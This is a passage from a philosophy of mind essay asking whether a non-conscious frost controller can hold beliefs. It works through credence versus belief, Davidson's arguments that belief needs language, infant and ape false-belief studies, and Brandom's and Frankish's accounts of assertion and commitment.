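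Elliott agrees with David Christensen that credence does more than guide choices. Confidence can also make someone come across well at a party, or improve an athlete's performance. In a simplified model, Elliott gives three unnamed roles weights of 3, 2 and 1, and requires a state to score at least 4. A state therefore needs the first role and at least one other. If we assign 3 to guiding choices, 2 to responding to evidence and 1 to everything else, the controller's stored probability scores 5 and passes.

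These weights are only illustrative, and Elliott's final definition covers human beings and refers to how a state works in a typical, well-functioning human. Someone who thinks silent assertion or a feeling of confidence is essential to credence could weight it heavily enough to exclude the controller, and facts about choices can't settle which weights are right.

### Credence and belief

Even if the controller has credences, it may still not believe anything, because people seem able to be highly confident of something without believing it. Suppose Amina holds one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with exactly one winning ticket. Her credence that her ticket will lose is 0.9999. But if someone asks whether it will lose, she may say that it almost certainly will but that she doesn't yet believe it will, and she keeps the ticket.

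The simplest account of how the two attitudes relate is that belief is credence above some threshold, perhaps 0.95 or 0.99. It explains why people usually believe what they are very confident of, but it implies that Amina believes her ticket will lose. It also implies that she believes each of the other 9,999 tickets will lose, even though she believes that one of the 10,000 will win. Defenders of the threshold usually accept this and deny that someone who believes each of many claims must also believe that they are all true.

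The next morning's news is a harder case for defenders of a threshold. Amina reads in the newspaper that ticket 4,217 won, and believes it. If the newspaper misprints one result in a thousand, her credence that 4,217 won is about 0.999. That is lower than her earlier credence that her own ticket would lose, so any threshold that counts her credence about the winner as a belief must also count the earlier one. The defender has to say that Amina did believe her ticket would lose and was merely reluctant to say so.

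Some philosophers think belief requires much less confidence than this. Brian Weatherson (2024), in the chapter *Belief*, discusses an argument by Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre in which a television panellist says "I think Tranmere will win" the Champions League. She can say this sincerely even if she gives Tranmere a very low probability of winning, as long as she thinks every other team is less likely to win. If thinking is believing, belief can be very weak. By this standard, a controller with credences would believe after one cold signal that the night will be mild, since it gives that a probability of 0.57, even though it would be running the heater. Weatherson sets this everyday sense of belief aside because he is interested in the state that amounts to knowledge when all goes well, and the panellist can't reasonably think she knows that Tranmere will win.

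Another account instead explains credence as a kind of belief. Amina's credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose is then just her belief that the probability of its losing is 0.9999. This has the advantage of requiring only one sort of attitude, and it would explain how she can consistently refuse to believe that the ticket will lose. But its defenders need to specify what kind of probability the belief is about. Elliott also objects that the account gets the subject matter of credences wrong. He is confident that he will never be a karaoke world champion, and he says this confidence is about his singing, not a probability. A young child can also be more confident that her mother is in the kitchen than in the garden, presumably without any concept of probability.

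Weatherson treats belief and high credence as different attitudes because people reason with them differently. When someone relies on a belief, she stops considering the possibility that it is false, whereas a high credence leaves that possibility open. In his example, two Boston Red Sox fans, Sully and Mack, can each take one of two free bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year's World Series, and the other pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year's.

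Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees that the second bet pays more if they win and the same if they don't. Mack is almost sure of the year but wonders whether it was 2005, so he weighs the probabilities and concludes that the second bet is very likely to be better. Both choose the same bet, but only Sully takes the 2004 result as given. Weatherson proposes that someone believes a proposition only if there is some possible decision, however unlikely, in which she would take it as given.

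The controller reasons like Mack. However strongly the signals favour frost, its calculation still includes the possibility of a mild night, so it doesn't take frost as given and doesn't believe that frost is coming. In a looser sense it does take some things for granted, since its calculation never allows for the sensor being less reliable than the factory figures or for heating not costing 30. But unlike Sully, it doesn't use what it takes for granted to work out that one option is at least as good as the other whatever happens, so it fails Weatherson's condition for these assumptions too.

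If credence is belief about probabilities, nobody can have a credence without a belief, so a defender of the argument has to say that the controller's 0.43 isn't a credence. On the threshold account, something with a credence of 0.43 in frost believes neither that frost will come nor that it won't. After a "not cold" signal, however, the controller gives a mild night a probability of 0.97. With a threshold of 0.95, it would then believe that the night will be mild, assuming that its stored number is a credence. On Weatherson's account, something can have a credence of even 0.9999 and still have no belief on the matter.

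So on two of the three accounts, someone can model uncertainty about a proposition and act on it without believing that proposition or its negation. Amina does this on Weatherson's account, and she is conscious and speaks fluently. This supports the argument's distinction between modelling and believing, but only for one proposition at a time. Amina believes that there are 10,000 tickets and that one will win, and she uses those beliefs to arrive at 0.9999. Her case doesn't show that an agent could have credences and no beliefs at all, which is the argument's claim about the controller.

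Her case also doesn't connect belief with language. The cruder controller, which turns a high enough probability into the plain statement "frost" and acts on that, does take frost as given. It comes closer to Weatherson's condition than the original controller does, though neither can assert or defend anything. Anyone who wants to deny it beliefs because it takes no part in a language game has to show that taking something as given isn't enough for belief.

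## Whether belief requires language

Davidson gave the best-known arguments that only a creature with language can believe anything, mainly in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). He had dogs and infants in mind, but his arguments would also exclude the frost controller, including the cruder version that takes frost as given. He took language to be the ability to express one's thoughts in speech and to understand other people's speech. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* that Davidson would not have denied beliefs to a person who merely stays silent. But a dog can never state or endorse anything, so if dogs have beliefs, premise 2 is false as it stands.

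### A dog, a cat and an oak

The standard example comes from Norman Malcolm's lecture "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972). A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this and stands barking up the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Malcolm agreed, but he distinguished thinking that p from having the thought that p. The dog thinks that the cat is up the oak, but it would be odd to say that the thought "the cat is up the oak" occurred to him. People, too, often think that something is so without having the thought. A woman who reaches for the light switch as she comes home thinks that it is by the door, even if no thought about the switch crosses her mind. Malcolm held that having thoughts requires language but thinking that p does not. Thinking that p, in his sense, is very close to believing p, so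 on his view a dog can believe things.

Davidson used the same dog to argue for the opposite conclusion. His first argument relies on holism, the view that a belief gets its content from its place among many others:

- H1. A belief is about trees only if the believer has many other beliefs about trees, such as that they have leaves and roots and don't fly.
- H2. Without speech, nothing a dog does could show that it has these other beliefs.
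- H3. So nobody is justified in saying that the dog believes anything about a tree.

Couto (2022) adds that Davidson had no fixed list of required beliefs in mind. Davidson also saw a problem with describing what the dog believes. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, it is unclear whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. In Couto's version, a dog called Fido wags his tail when his owner, who is the President of the United States, comes home. Many descriptions of Fido's belief fit his behaviour equally well, and we can't ask him which is right.

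Dogs have more to do with trees than H2 suggests. A dog walks round them, marks them, expects cats to climb them and waits at the bottom for the cat to come down. He has no beliefs about roots, but it isn't obvious why he would need them to have beliefs about trees. People can have beliefs about things they know much less about. Someone may remember from school that boron is a chemical element and know nothing else about it. Most of us would say she believes boron is an element, even though she couldn't pick it out from a tray of powders.

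A defender of Davidson can reply that a speaker who knows little about boron relies on other people. She has the word "boron" and could ask chemists, who know what it refers to. This seems right about boron, but it makes language a substitute for a rich network of one's own beliefs, and a dog with enough experience of trees wouldn't need that substitute.

Behaviour can sometimes show under which description a creature believes something about an object. Suppose Fido greets his owner at the door but growls when the same man comes in wearing a motorcycle helmet. Fido takes one man in two different ways, much as Lois Lane does with Superman and Clark Kent. Even if his owner were the President, no such behaviour would show that Fido believes the President is home, but the natural conclusion is that he lacks that particular belief. Roskies also finds a fallacy in the argument from definite content.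 Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, beliefs require language only if nothing else has definite content. And if beliefs did need a language-like medium, it might be Fodor's inner language of thought, which a creature could have without being able to speak.

Hans-Johann Glock (2000) takes a position between Davidson's and the view that language makes no difference. He holds that animals without language can have thoughts, including beliefs, but only simple ones that they can express in what they do. This makes sense of Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect a beating but not a beating tomorrow. A dog can show that it expects a beating now by cowering, but it is hard to think what it could do today to show that it expects one tomorrow.

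Couto thinks that neither holism nor the problem of descriptions is conclusive by itself, and that Davidson's case depends on his argument about the concept of belief.

### Knowing that one can be wrong

Roskies sets out that argument roughly as follows:

- C1. Anything that hopes, fears or has any other attitude to a proposition also has beliefs.
- C2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
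- C3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
- C4. So anything that has attitudes to propositions has language.

C1 is fairly uncontroversial. Davidson's reason for C2 was that beliefs can be false, and he thought a creature has beliefs only if it can understand that it might be mistaken. The teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with male wasps that try to mate with the hammer orchid, part of which resembles a female wasp. According to the notes, a man fooled in a similar way could have a mistaken belief, but the wasp "just does what it does" and has no belief at all.

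Davidson took having the concept of belief to involve having a belief about some belief. C2 then has the odd consequence that a child could not start with a few simple beliefs about toys and later form beliefs about beliefs. She would have to acquire both together. Roskies objects that belief seems to come first, because a creature must be able to believe things before it can believe things about its beliefs. Davidson could answer that the two abilities develop together and gradually, but that doesn't give us a reason to accept C2.

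In "Rational Animals", Davidson suggested surprise as a test for the concept of belief. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find none, I am surprised because I notice that what I believed was false. This test is helpful because it makes evidence other than speech relevant. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at events that violate their expectations. If longer looking shows surprise, and surprise shows the concept of belief, then creatures that can't speak have the concept, which seems to count against C3.

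But longer looking may show much less than Davidson meant by surprise. Roskies suggests that the infant could form an image of two toys, compare it with what she sees and trust her eyes over the image, and counts this as grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. By that standard, the frost controller comes close to having the same grasp, since it follows its sensor whenever a signal conflicts with its estimate. An engineer could even add a light that flashes whenever the controller receives a signal to which it had assigned a low probability. If this were enough for the concept of belief, C2 would hardly exclude anything. A defender of Davidson can fairly say that he meant something more demanding, and Couto notes that in later papers he replaced surprise with the concept of belief itself. The defender still has to explain why the more demanding version requires language.

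### Two monkeys and a lion

Davidson's explanation is that the idea of a mistake comes from communication. He called the process triangulation, because it involves two creatures and an object to which both respond:

- T1. A believer must grasp the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be.
- T2. A creature can grasp this difference only by comparing its responses to a shared object with another creature's responses.
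- T3. This comparison requires each creature to interpret the other's speech.
- T4. So only a creature that interprets speech has beliefs.

The teaching notes explain T2 with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each learns to climb a tree when the other screams, just as it would if it saw a lion itself. One day the light is poor, and one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a wrong response. A monkey living alone might also confuse a lion with a gazelle, and suffer for it, but Davidson thought it could never realise it had made a mistake.

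Davidson also used triangulation to explain what thoughts are about. When a child learns to say "lion", the causes of her saying it include the lion, the light reflected from it and the stimulation of her eyes. Her word refers to the lion because the lion is the cause she shares with her teacher. Davidson thought there would be no grounds for choosing one of these causes over the others without the teacher.

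Roskies objects that nothing in this process requires speech, since the monkeys in the story only scream and climb. She also thinks triangulation can't be the source of the idea of an objective world, because a monkey must already treat another monkey as part of the world outside itself to use the other's response as a check on its own.

Davidson had an answer to the first objection. Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and adults appear to correct them. But Davidson thought, as Couto explains, that correction can change what a creature tends to do without teaching it that what it did was incorrect. He compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The orchard example lends this some support. An engineer could link three frost controllers so that each one ignores its own sensor when its reading differs from those of the other two.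 The controllers would respond to the weather and to each other, but it would be strange to say that any of them had learned what a mistake is.

So comparison and correction aren't enough. Davidson also had to show that language supplies what is missing, but his own account of how children learn to talk makes this difficult. In a passage that Couto quotes, a teacher rewards a learner for making the right sounds in the right situations, and Davidson says all the relations involved are causal. He counts the learner's responses as thoughts once they become "complex enough to deserve the term". If correction only adjusts tendencies in vervets, he needs to explain when and why it starts to do more in children. He could answer that children's responses are more complex, but then a creature's responses might be complex enough without talking.

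Couto doesn't think Davidson meant to deny that animals have beliefs. On her reading, he claimed only that we could never confirm that they do, because we could always explain their behaviour in some other way. She cites "Thought and Talk", where he admits that "we need not accept" the proposal he has outlined. If she is right, Davidson's arguments don't support premise 2, since animals could have beliefs even if nobody could confirm that they do.

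An interpretationist who denies that last point has to explain why an interpreter should ignore everything an animal does. Roskies notes that many animals forage almost optimally, which beliefs and desires would explain. This is only modest evidence, because a sensor wired directly to a heater can also behave optimally. But evidence doesn't have to be decisive to count, and Roskies gives the example of a rash, which is evidence of Lyme disease even though many people with rashes don't have the disease.

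### Tests of false belief

Psychologists test for one demanding version of the concept of belief, the understanding that someone else can be wrong. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reviews the test's history. In the original 1983 study, by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, children heard about a boy called Maxi who put chocolate in a cupboard. While he was away, his mother moved it to another cupboard, and the children had to say where he would look for it. None of the three-year-olds answered correctly, and children began to do so between the ages of four and six. In a 1987 version, children found a pencil in a box made for Smarties, a brand of sweets, and had to say what a friend who hadn't looked inside would think was in it. This was also too hard for three-year-olds. A 2001 meta-analysis found that fewer than 20% of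 children passed such tests at two and a half, and about half did at three and a half.

These results are a problem for C2. As Roskies points out, children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. If having the concept of belief means being able to pass the Maxi test, these children have beliefs without the concept.

C2 could still be defended if children understood false beliefs much earlier than the test suggests. Some evidence suggests that the test is too hard for reasons unrelated to belief. In a study by Clements and Perner (1994), children aged between three and four and a half looked towards the place where someone wrongly believed an object to be, but more than half pointed to the wrong place when asked.

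Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) tested 15-month-olds. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without the actor seeing. When the actor had a false belief, the infants looked longer if she reached for the toy's real location than if she reached for the place where she had left it. This suggests they expected her to act on her false belief. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that 25-month-olds also look towards the place where a mistaken person is about to search.

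If infants who can barely talk understand false beliefs, C3 is false, though C2 may still be true. Infants could also produce these results without understanding belief, for example by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes accounts on which infants predict the actor's behavior from something simpler than a representation of her belief.

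The findings have also been hard to replicate. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found no clear evidence in looking times that 18-month-olds predicted what a mistaken person would do, although the study did replicate two-year-olds' sensitivity to other people's ignorance. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four non-verbal tests, and the results for anticipatory looking and spontaneous communication didn't replicate.

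Kampis, Kármán and colleagues ran the most direct check on Southgate's study, reported in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021). The team, which included two of the original authors, tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months with materials as close as possible to the originals. Only about half of the children looked towards the place where the person was about to act. This is weak evidence that two-year-olds don't understand false beliefs, because the method may not elicit predictions reliably. Similar studies have often found that children fail to anticipate actions even when nobody is mistaken.

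An international group of laboratories has since tried to fix the method before testing belief again. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Participants watched animated films in which one character chases another through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The character being chased hides in one box, then moves to the other. The chaser either watches all of this or is away and misses it, then enters the tunnel. Eye-trackers recorded which exit the viewers looked at while the chaser was out of sight. Viewers who keep track of what the chaser knows should look at the exit near the final hiding place more often when the chaser saw the move.

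Adults clearly did this, but the toddlers didn't. The full manuscript, which Zimmer co-wrote with many others and includes in her dissertation, reports Bayes factors. A Bayes factor shows how many times more probable the data are on one hypothesis than on another. For the direction of the first look, the factor in favour of a difference between knowledge and ignorance was over 1,000 for adults but only 2.4 for toddlers, which is close to no evidence. For the share of looking time, the toddlers' factor was 21.2, but they looked at the exit near the hiding place more when the chaser was ignorant, the opposite of the expected pattern.

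Schuwerk and colleagues can't tell whether toddlers lack the ability or the task failed to bring it out. They also tested only whether toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which most researchers consider easier than understanding false belief. The strongest claims about infants therefore look much less secure than they did in 2007. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a reply to Baillargeon and others by researchers in this dispute, treats the question as still open.

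Evidence from apes is more recent. Earlier experiments had found no reliable sign that chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans understand false beliefs. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes a 2016 study in which Christopher Krupenye and colleagues gave great apes an anticipatory-looking test designed for infants. Eye tracking showed that the apes passed, looking towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports a positive result with a different method, in which the apes had to help someone. The second result matters because the first relies on the kind of test that later gave poor results with toddlers. Apes might also be following the rule that people search where they last saw things. They at least seem to take account of what others can see, since they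 tend to go for food that a dominant ape can't see.

Davidson's argument has a problem however these disputes are resolved. If infants or apes understand false beliefs, the concept of belief doesn't require language. If children understand false beliefs only from about age four, younger children have beliefs without having the concept of belief. Roskies thinks the argument looks convincing only because the meaning of "concept of belief" changes between C2 and C3. The table gives the three meanings she considers.

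| Meaning of "concept of belief" | Does every believer need it (C2)? | Does it require language (C3)? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that someone can have a false belief | No, because three-year-olds have beliefs | Possibly, unless infants or apes have it |
| Grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly | No, if surprise is enough to show it |
| Attributing beliefs to others to explain what they do | Nobody has shown this | Unclear |

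C2 is most plausible on the middle meaning and C3 on the first, but the argument is valid only if both use the same meaning.

Davidson's argument is most likely to succeed on the last meaning. In 2015, Roskies found no compelling evidence that other animals attribute beliefs in this sense, though the later ape studies provide some. There is also evidence that language helps children acquire the concept. Zimmer cites research in which training with words for mental states improved children's understanding of knowledge and ignorance before they were three. In one of her own experiments, 27-month-olds distinguished "know" from "think". But this shows only that language helps children who are learning to talk. Even if attributing beliefs did require language, Davidson would still need a reason to think that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others in order to have its own.

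### What would be left of the requirement

Someone who rejects Davidson's arguments could still think that to believe something is to be ready to assent to a sentence. Ruth Barcan Marcus rejected this view in "Some Revisionary Proposals about Belief and Believing" (1990). She took the objects of belief to be states of affairs, such as there being water ahead. On her account, to believe that there is water ahead is to be disposed to act as if there were, given one's desires, needs and circumstances. Saying "there's water ahead" is only one way to do so. A thirsty man and his dog who both run towards a mirage can therefore have the same false belief, although only the man can put it into words. And if the thirsty man says that there is water ahead but walks the other way, his words alone don't show that he believes it.

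Her account easily allows dogs to have beliefs, but it may allow machines to have them too. The cruder controller acts as if frost were coming when it drains the pipes and cancels the pickers. To exclude it, a follower of Marcus would have to say that it has no desires or needs, only a figure for the cost of frozen blossom. She would then need an account of desire that includes the dog and excludes the controller without relying on language, which the dog lacks.

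Even if dogs, infants and apes have beliefs, some kinds of belief may require language. Davidson remarked that it would be absurd to try to find out whether someone believes there is a largest prime number without asking them. It is hard to see how a creature without symbols could have any belief about that. Symbols also seem to help with more ordinary thoughts. In an experiment Roskies describes, chimpanzees had to classify relations between objects, such as whether the two things in a pair were the same or different. Untrained chimpanzees failed, but those that had learned to associate tokens with "same" and "different" succeeded.

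Language may also be necessary for holding beliefs in a way that allows one to question them. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that children come to understand belief in two steps. Infants and toddlers first respond practically to a misinformed person while interacting with them. Only at preschool age can children reflect on the person's view and judge that it is false. A similar distinction could separate a dog that acts on a belief from a person who can ask whether her own belief is true. It would be close to Malcolm's distinction between thinking that p and having the thought that p. Sellars and Brandom's emphasis on giving reasons applies to the person's way of believing.

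Premise 2 could then be true of beliefs that a believer can examine and defend, but false of belief in general. If so, the conclusion of the main argument would be only that an entity without consciousness can't have beliefs of this reflective kind. Whether it could have the kind a dog has would remain open. The frost controller is too simple for this to help its case much, but a robot that learned its way around the orchard as a dog does would be a more serious candidate.

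None of this evidence counts for or against the view that belief requires consciousness. Dogs, apes and infants presumably have experiences, so someone who holds that view can accept that they have beliefs. The experiments also couldn't have tested the view, because they record only what a creature says, does or looks at. An engineer could program a camera to turn towards the box where an actor last saw a toy, and it would pass an anticipatory-looking test without feeling anything.

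## Stating and endorsing what one's model says

Even if Davidson's arguments worked, they would show only that a believer needs language. Under Premise 2, a believer also uses language to state what its model contains, and answers for what it states. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed this idea most fully. If they are right about what it takes to make a claim, a machine could repeatedly produce the sentence "frost is coming" without claiming anything.

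### What a speaker takes on

Brandom (2018) says in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* that making a claim means using one's authority to make oneself responsible for something. Someone who says that the bridge is closed owes her listeners a reason if they ask for one. She can't then say that she drove over it a minute ago unless she explains herself or takes the claim back. Her listeners may rely on what she said and repeat it. In an example from Lance, when someone says with good reason that there is a tiger nearby, everyone else may abandon work they were obliged to do and climb a tree.

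Stating and endorsing a claim takes more than responding reliably to the world. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, imagines a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red and is as reliable as any person. A thermometer responds just as reliably to temperature, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. Human observers need reliable responses too, but Brandom thinks they also need to understand what they are saying.

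Suppose the parrot sits on a signalman's shoulder, and both say "That's red" when the signal changes. The signalman knows it follows that the signal is coloured, that it isn't green and that the train should stop. If a colleague points out that he is wearing red-tinted goggles, he will take his statement back. The parrot does none of this. A passenger who knows the parrot's record can use its squawk as a nurse uses a thermometer, but the passenger, not the parrot, concludes that the signal is red.

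Unlike the parrot, the signalman therefore endorses a claim and is committed to it. That claim belongs to a network of reasons, in which some claims support it and it supports or rules out others. It follows that nobody can have just one concept. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compares having only one concept to the sound of one hand clapping.

An engineer could give the frost controller a small network of this kind by adding a display that reads "frost tonight" when the probability of frost exceeds 0.4. She could also add rules that remove the message "mild night", add "the pond may freeze" and cancel everything if the sensor develops a fault. The machine would then get from one sentence to others correctly, but it is harder to see what would count as its endorsing any of them. If no frost comes, the grower may trust the display less or complain to the manufacturer,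 as she could with a thermometer. The controller can't accept the blame or argue that the forecast was reasonable. On an account like Brandom's, that is a good reason to say it has made no claim.

The account fits small children and dogs less well. A two-year-old may know that the red cup isn't the blue one without knowing that red things are coloured. Brandom requires only a practical grasp of some of the inferences, so the child can partly meet his requirement. But a dog that stops searching the hedge when it sees a cat run up a tree also seems to have a practical grasp of what follows from the cat's being in the tree. Sellars excludes the dog because he holds that grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word. Anyone who doubts that belief requires language will want an argument for that view, and Davidson's attempts to provide one ran into difficulties.

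Brandom's account also gives no support to premise 3. The parrot presumably has experiences and the thermometer has none, yet both fall short for the same reason. Brandom says the difference between a device that merely responds and an animal that also feels isn't essential for Sellars's purposes. He also thinks his approach could help explain the prospects for artificial sapience, meaning conceptual understanding, in computers that feel nothing. Someone who relies on him for premise 2 needs a different source for the claim that only conscious beings can make claims.

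### "I believe" and Moore's paradox

Ludwig Wittgenstein linked belief with taking a stand for a different reason, which came from a puzzle that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had noticed. Nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining and I do not believe it", even though both parts could be true, since people sometimes fail to notice the rain. The problem disappears if we change the person or the tense, as in "It is raining and she doesn't believe it" or "It was raining and I didn't believe it". It also disappears if we only suppose the sentence is true, as in "Suppose that it is raining and I don't believe it".

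In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein concluded that someone who says "I believe it is raining" is usually making a claim about the weather, perhaps a cautious one, rather than describing her mind as she would with "I have a headache". If she says that it is raining and adds that she doesn't believe it, she takes back what she has just said. If "I believe" did describe her mind in that way, Moore's sentence would report one fact about the weather and another about the speaker, and it would be hard to see why nobody could report both. Wittgenstein also remarked that a verb meaning "to believe falsely" would have no use in the first person present. I can say that my neighbour falsely believes the shop is open, but once I recognise a belief of my own as false, I no longer hold it.

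A similar mismatch in the frost controller would not be paradoxical. Suppose its display has one line for the weather and another for the contents of its memory, and a loose wire makes them read "frost tonight" and "stored probability of frost: 0.03". The grower would have the fault repaired. The two lines don't amount to someone taking a position and immediately withdrawing it.

This is good evidence that people use "I believe" to commit themselves, but much weaker evidence that having a belief consists in being committed. "She believes it is raining" still seems to describe someone, and Moore's sentence has another explanation, which Moore favoured. A speaker who asserts that it is raining implies that she believes it, so if she then denies believing it, she contradicts what she implied. On this explanation, belief is a state that assertions normally express, and a creature could be in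 that state without asserting anything.

People also sometimes talk about their own beliefs as an observer would. A woman in therapy may notice how coldly she treats her brother and say, "I evidently believe that he betrayed me, although he didn't." She has inferred the belief from her behaviour and rejects it, so she isn't claiming, even cautiously, that he betrayed her. Her remark makes sense only if "believe" can describe a state that guides what someone does, whether or not they endorse it.

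### Answering for a claim without believing it

People can also defend claims they don't believe. In Lance's example, two people say that junk food is bad for you, one because she believes it and the other to play devil's advocate. Listeners can demand the same reasons from both, and both can give the same replies, but only the believer is inclined to avoid junk food. Lance points out that Brandom's main book, *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes speakers only by what they are committed to and entitled to claim, and that belief isn't part of its official vocabulary.

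Lance also imagines a man he calls Clinton, who often asserts things he isn't prepared to act on, perhaps to see how people will receive them. He argues for them in the usual way. If someone refutes one of them, he avoids acting against what is now publicly established, because he hates criticism. He seems to meet every public standard for answering for what he says, but most people would say he doesn't believe it.

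So stating and defending a proposition isn't sufficient for believing it. In his 2018 lectures, Brandom describes beliefs as the commitments people express when they sincerely assert something. This gives the right answer about Clinton, but only because of the word "sincerely". A sincere assertion is ordinarily one that the speaker believes, so a theory that explains belief by sincerity needs an account of sincerity that doesn't rely on belief. One option is that sincere claims match whatever guides the speaker's behaviour, which would bring back the kind of state that premise 2 was supposed to go beyond. Another is that sincere endorsement is a conscious act, which would build consciousness into premise 2.

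Lance wants to keep belief within a theory of this kind, and a comparison with bridge shows how unspoken states could matter to such a theory. A player may put a heart on a club only if she has no clubs, so the cards still in her hand help determine which plays are correct. Similarly, someone who predicts that the economy will grow should be able to say what will offset rising interest rates, even if nobody has asked yet. The comparison explains why a belief needn't be spoken to count in the game. But Clinton also has all his replies ready, so it doesn't explain why he isn't a believer.

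### Theories with two levels

Several philosophers have concluded that "belief" covers both credence, which comes in degrees, and assent, which is all or nothing. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, traces the idea to Ronald de Sousa, who proposed in 1971 that people can assent to a proposition by making a kind of bet on its truth. A juror's confidence in the defendant's guilt may rise and fall while she continues to assent to "he did it."

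Daniel Dennett built on this in "How to Change Your Mind", a chapter of *Brainstorms* (1978). He distinguished beliefs from opinions, which are commitments to the truth of sentences. Once people have a language, they have many sentences to sort into true and false. Dennett remembered one, "Balzac was married in Berditchev", which a character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads in a newspaper. He would have bet on it in a quiz, though without much conviction. He contrasted this with his perceptual beliefs at that moment, which didn't seem to him to take the form of sentences. People can have opinions about things they barely understand. Frankish thinks that "Quarks have half-integer spin" expresses a truth, and would repeat it if someone asked him for a fact about quarks, but could explain only very vaguely what it means.

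L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. In his view, someone who believes a claim is disposed to feel that it is true, while someone who accepts it adopts a policy of using it as a premise in reasoning. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent and build her case on it without feeling that it is true.

Frankish divides belief into basic belief and superbelief. A basic belief that rain is coming is a disposition to respond in ways that would be appropriate if rain were coming. A superbelief is a commitment to using something as a premise in explicit reasoning. Suppose someone commits to the premises that she should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a certain brand of crackers contains it. She concludes that she shouldn't eat the crackers and leaves them on the shelf.

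This example also shows where Frankish disagrees with Dennett, who held that beliefs and desires predict what people do, while opinions show only in what they say. In *if you want my opinion* (2007), a guest post on the philosophy blog The Splintered Mind, Frankish argues that opinions can play a central role in conscious decisions because of people's usually non-conscious attitudes towards those opinions. He concedes that many opinions have little effect on daily life. For example, few people are involved enough in politics for their political opinions to change much of what they do.

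| | Lower level and what it requires | Who has it | Upper level and what it requires | Who has it | Level called "belief" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Sousa | Credence, which varies by degrees | People and other animals | Assent, an all-or-nothing bet on truth | People | Lower, on Frankish's reading |
| Dennett | Behaviour that beliefs and desires reliably predict | People, animals and some machines | Opinion, a commitment to the truth of a sentence | Language users | Lower |
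| Cohen | A disposition to feel that something is true | Creatures with feelings | Acceptance, a policy of using something as a premise | Anyone who can adopt such a policy | Lower |
| Frankish | A disposition to act as if something were true | People, animals and some machines | Superbelief, a commitment to using something as a premise | People | Both |

All four can agree that people do something with sentences that dogs and frost controllers don't. But three of them use "belief" for the lower level, and Frankish uses it for both levels. So the argument may be right about this difference even though its conclusion is false. Showing that the controller has no opinions, in Dennett's sense, wouldn't show that it has no beliefs.

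Cohen defines belief in terms of feeling, so on his theory a machine without experience can't believe anything, as the argument concludes. But his definition of acceptance doesn't mention feeling. If a non-conscious machine could adopt policies for its own reasoning, it might be able to endorse propositions without being able to believe them. In that case, an inability to endorse propositions wouldn't explain its lack of belief.

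### What comes before the statement

The main objection to premise 2 is that people can put into words only what they already hold. Suppose that for thirty years a grower has checked the bottom corner of her orchard first on cold evenings. Her daughter asks why, and after a moment she says that cold air collects there. She seems to have believed this all along, and the belief seems to explain why she went there first.

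The weaker version of premise 2 can accommodate the grower, because she could have given her answer at any time, but not her dog, which avoids the bottom corner on the same evenings and lies down by the shed at the top. A defender of the premise can reply that the dog has information about the corner but no commitment to it. Information can guide behaviour without anyone having to answer for it, as a magnet guides Dretske's bacteria. The defender can then explain where the dog lies down without saying that it believes anything.

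Explication can also add detail to what was there before, or leave detail out. Frankish repeats Dennett's warning that a thermostat can't distinguish rooms or temperatures from other things. At most, it believes that "the something is too something", and anyone who describes it as believing that the room is too hot has added detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that the mind represents the world partly in the way a map does. A map with lakes to the east of a mountain has to show how many there are and where, but the sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves both open. So the grower's answer may differ in content from the state that had been guiding her, but that state could still have been a belief.

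The word "information" is too broad to capture what is distinctive about the dog's state. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich introduced the term "subdoxastic" for states that carry information and affect behaviour but lie below the level of belief. In the early stages of vision, for example, the visual system uses tiny differences between the images in the two eyes to work out how far away things are, but people can't use those differences for anything else, such as settling a bet about them. The dog's grasp of which corner is cold is much more flexible, since it keeps the dog away in March but may lead it to lie there in a heatwave. If both states are information without commitment, a defender of premise 2 needs another word for what distinguishes the dog's state, and most people already use "belief" for that.

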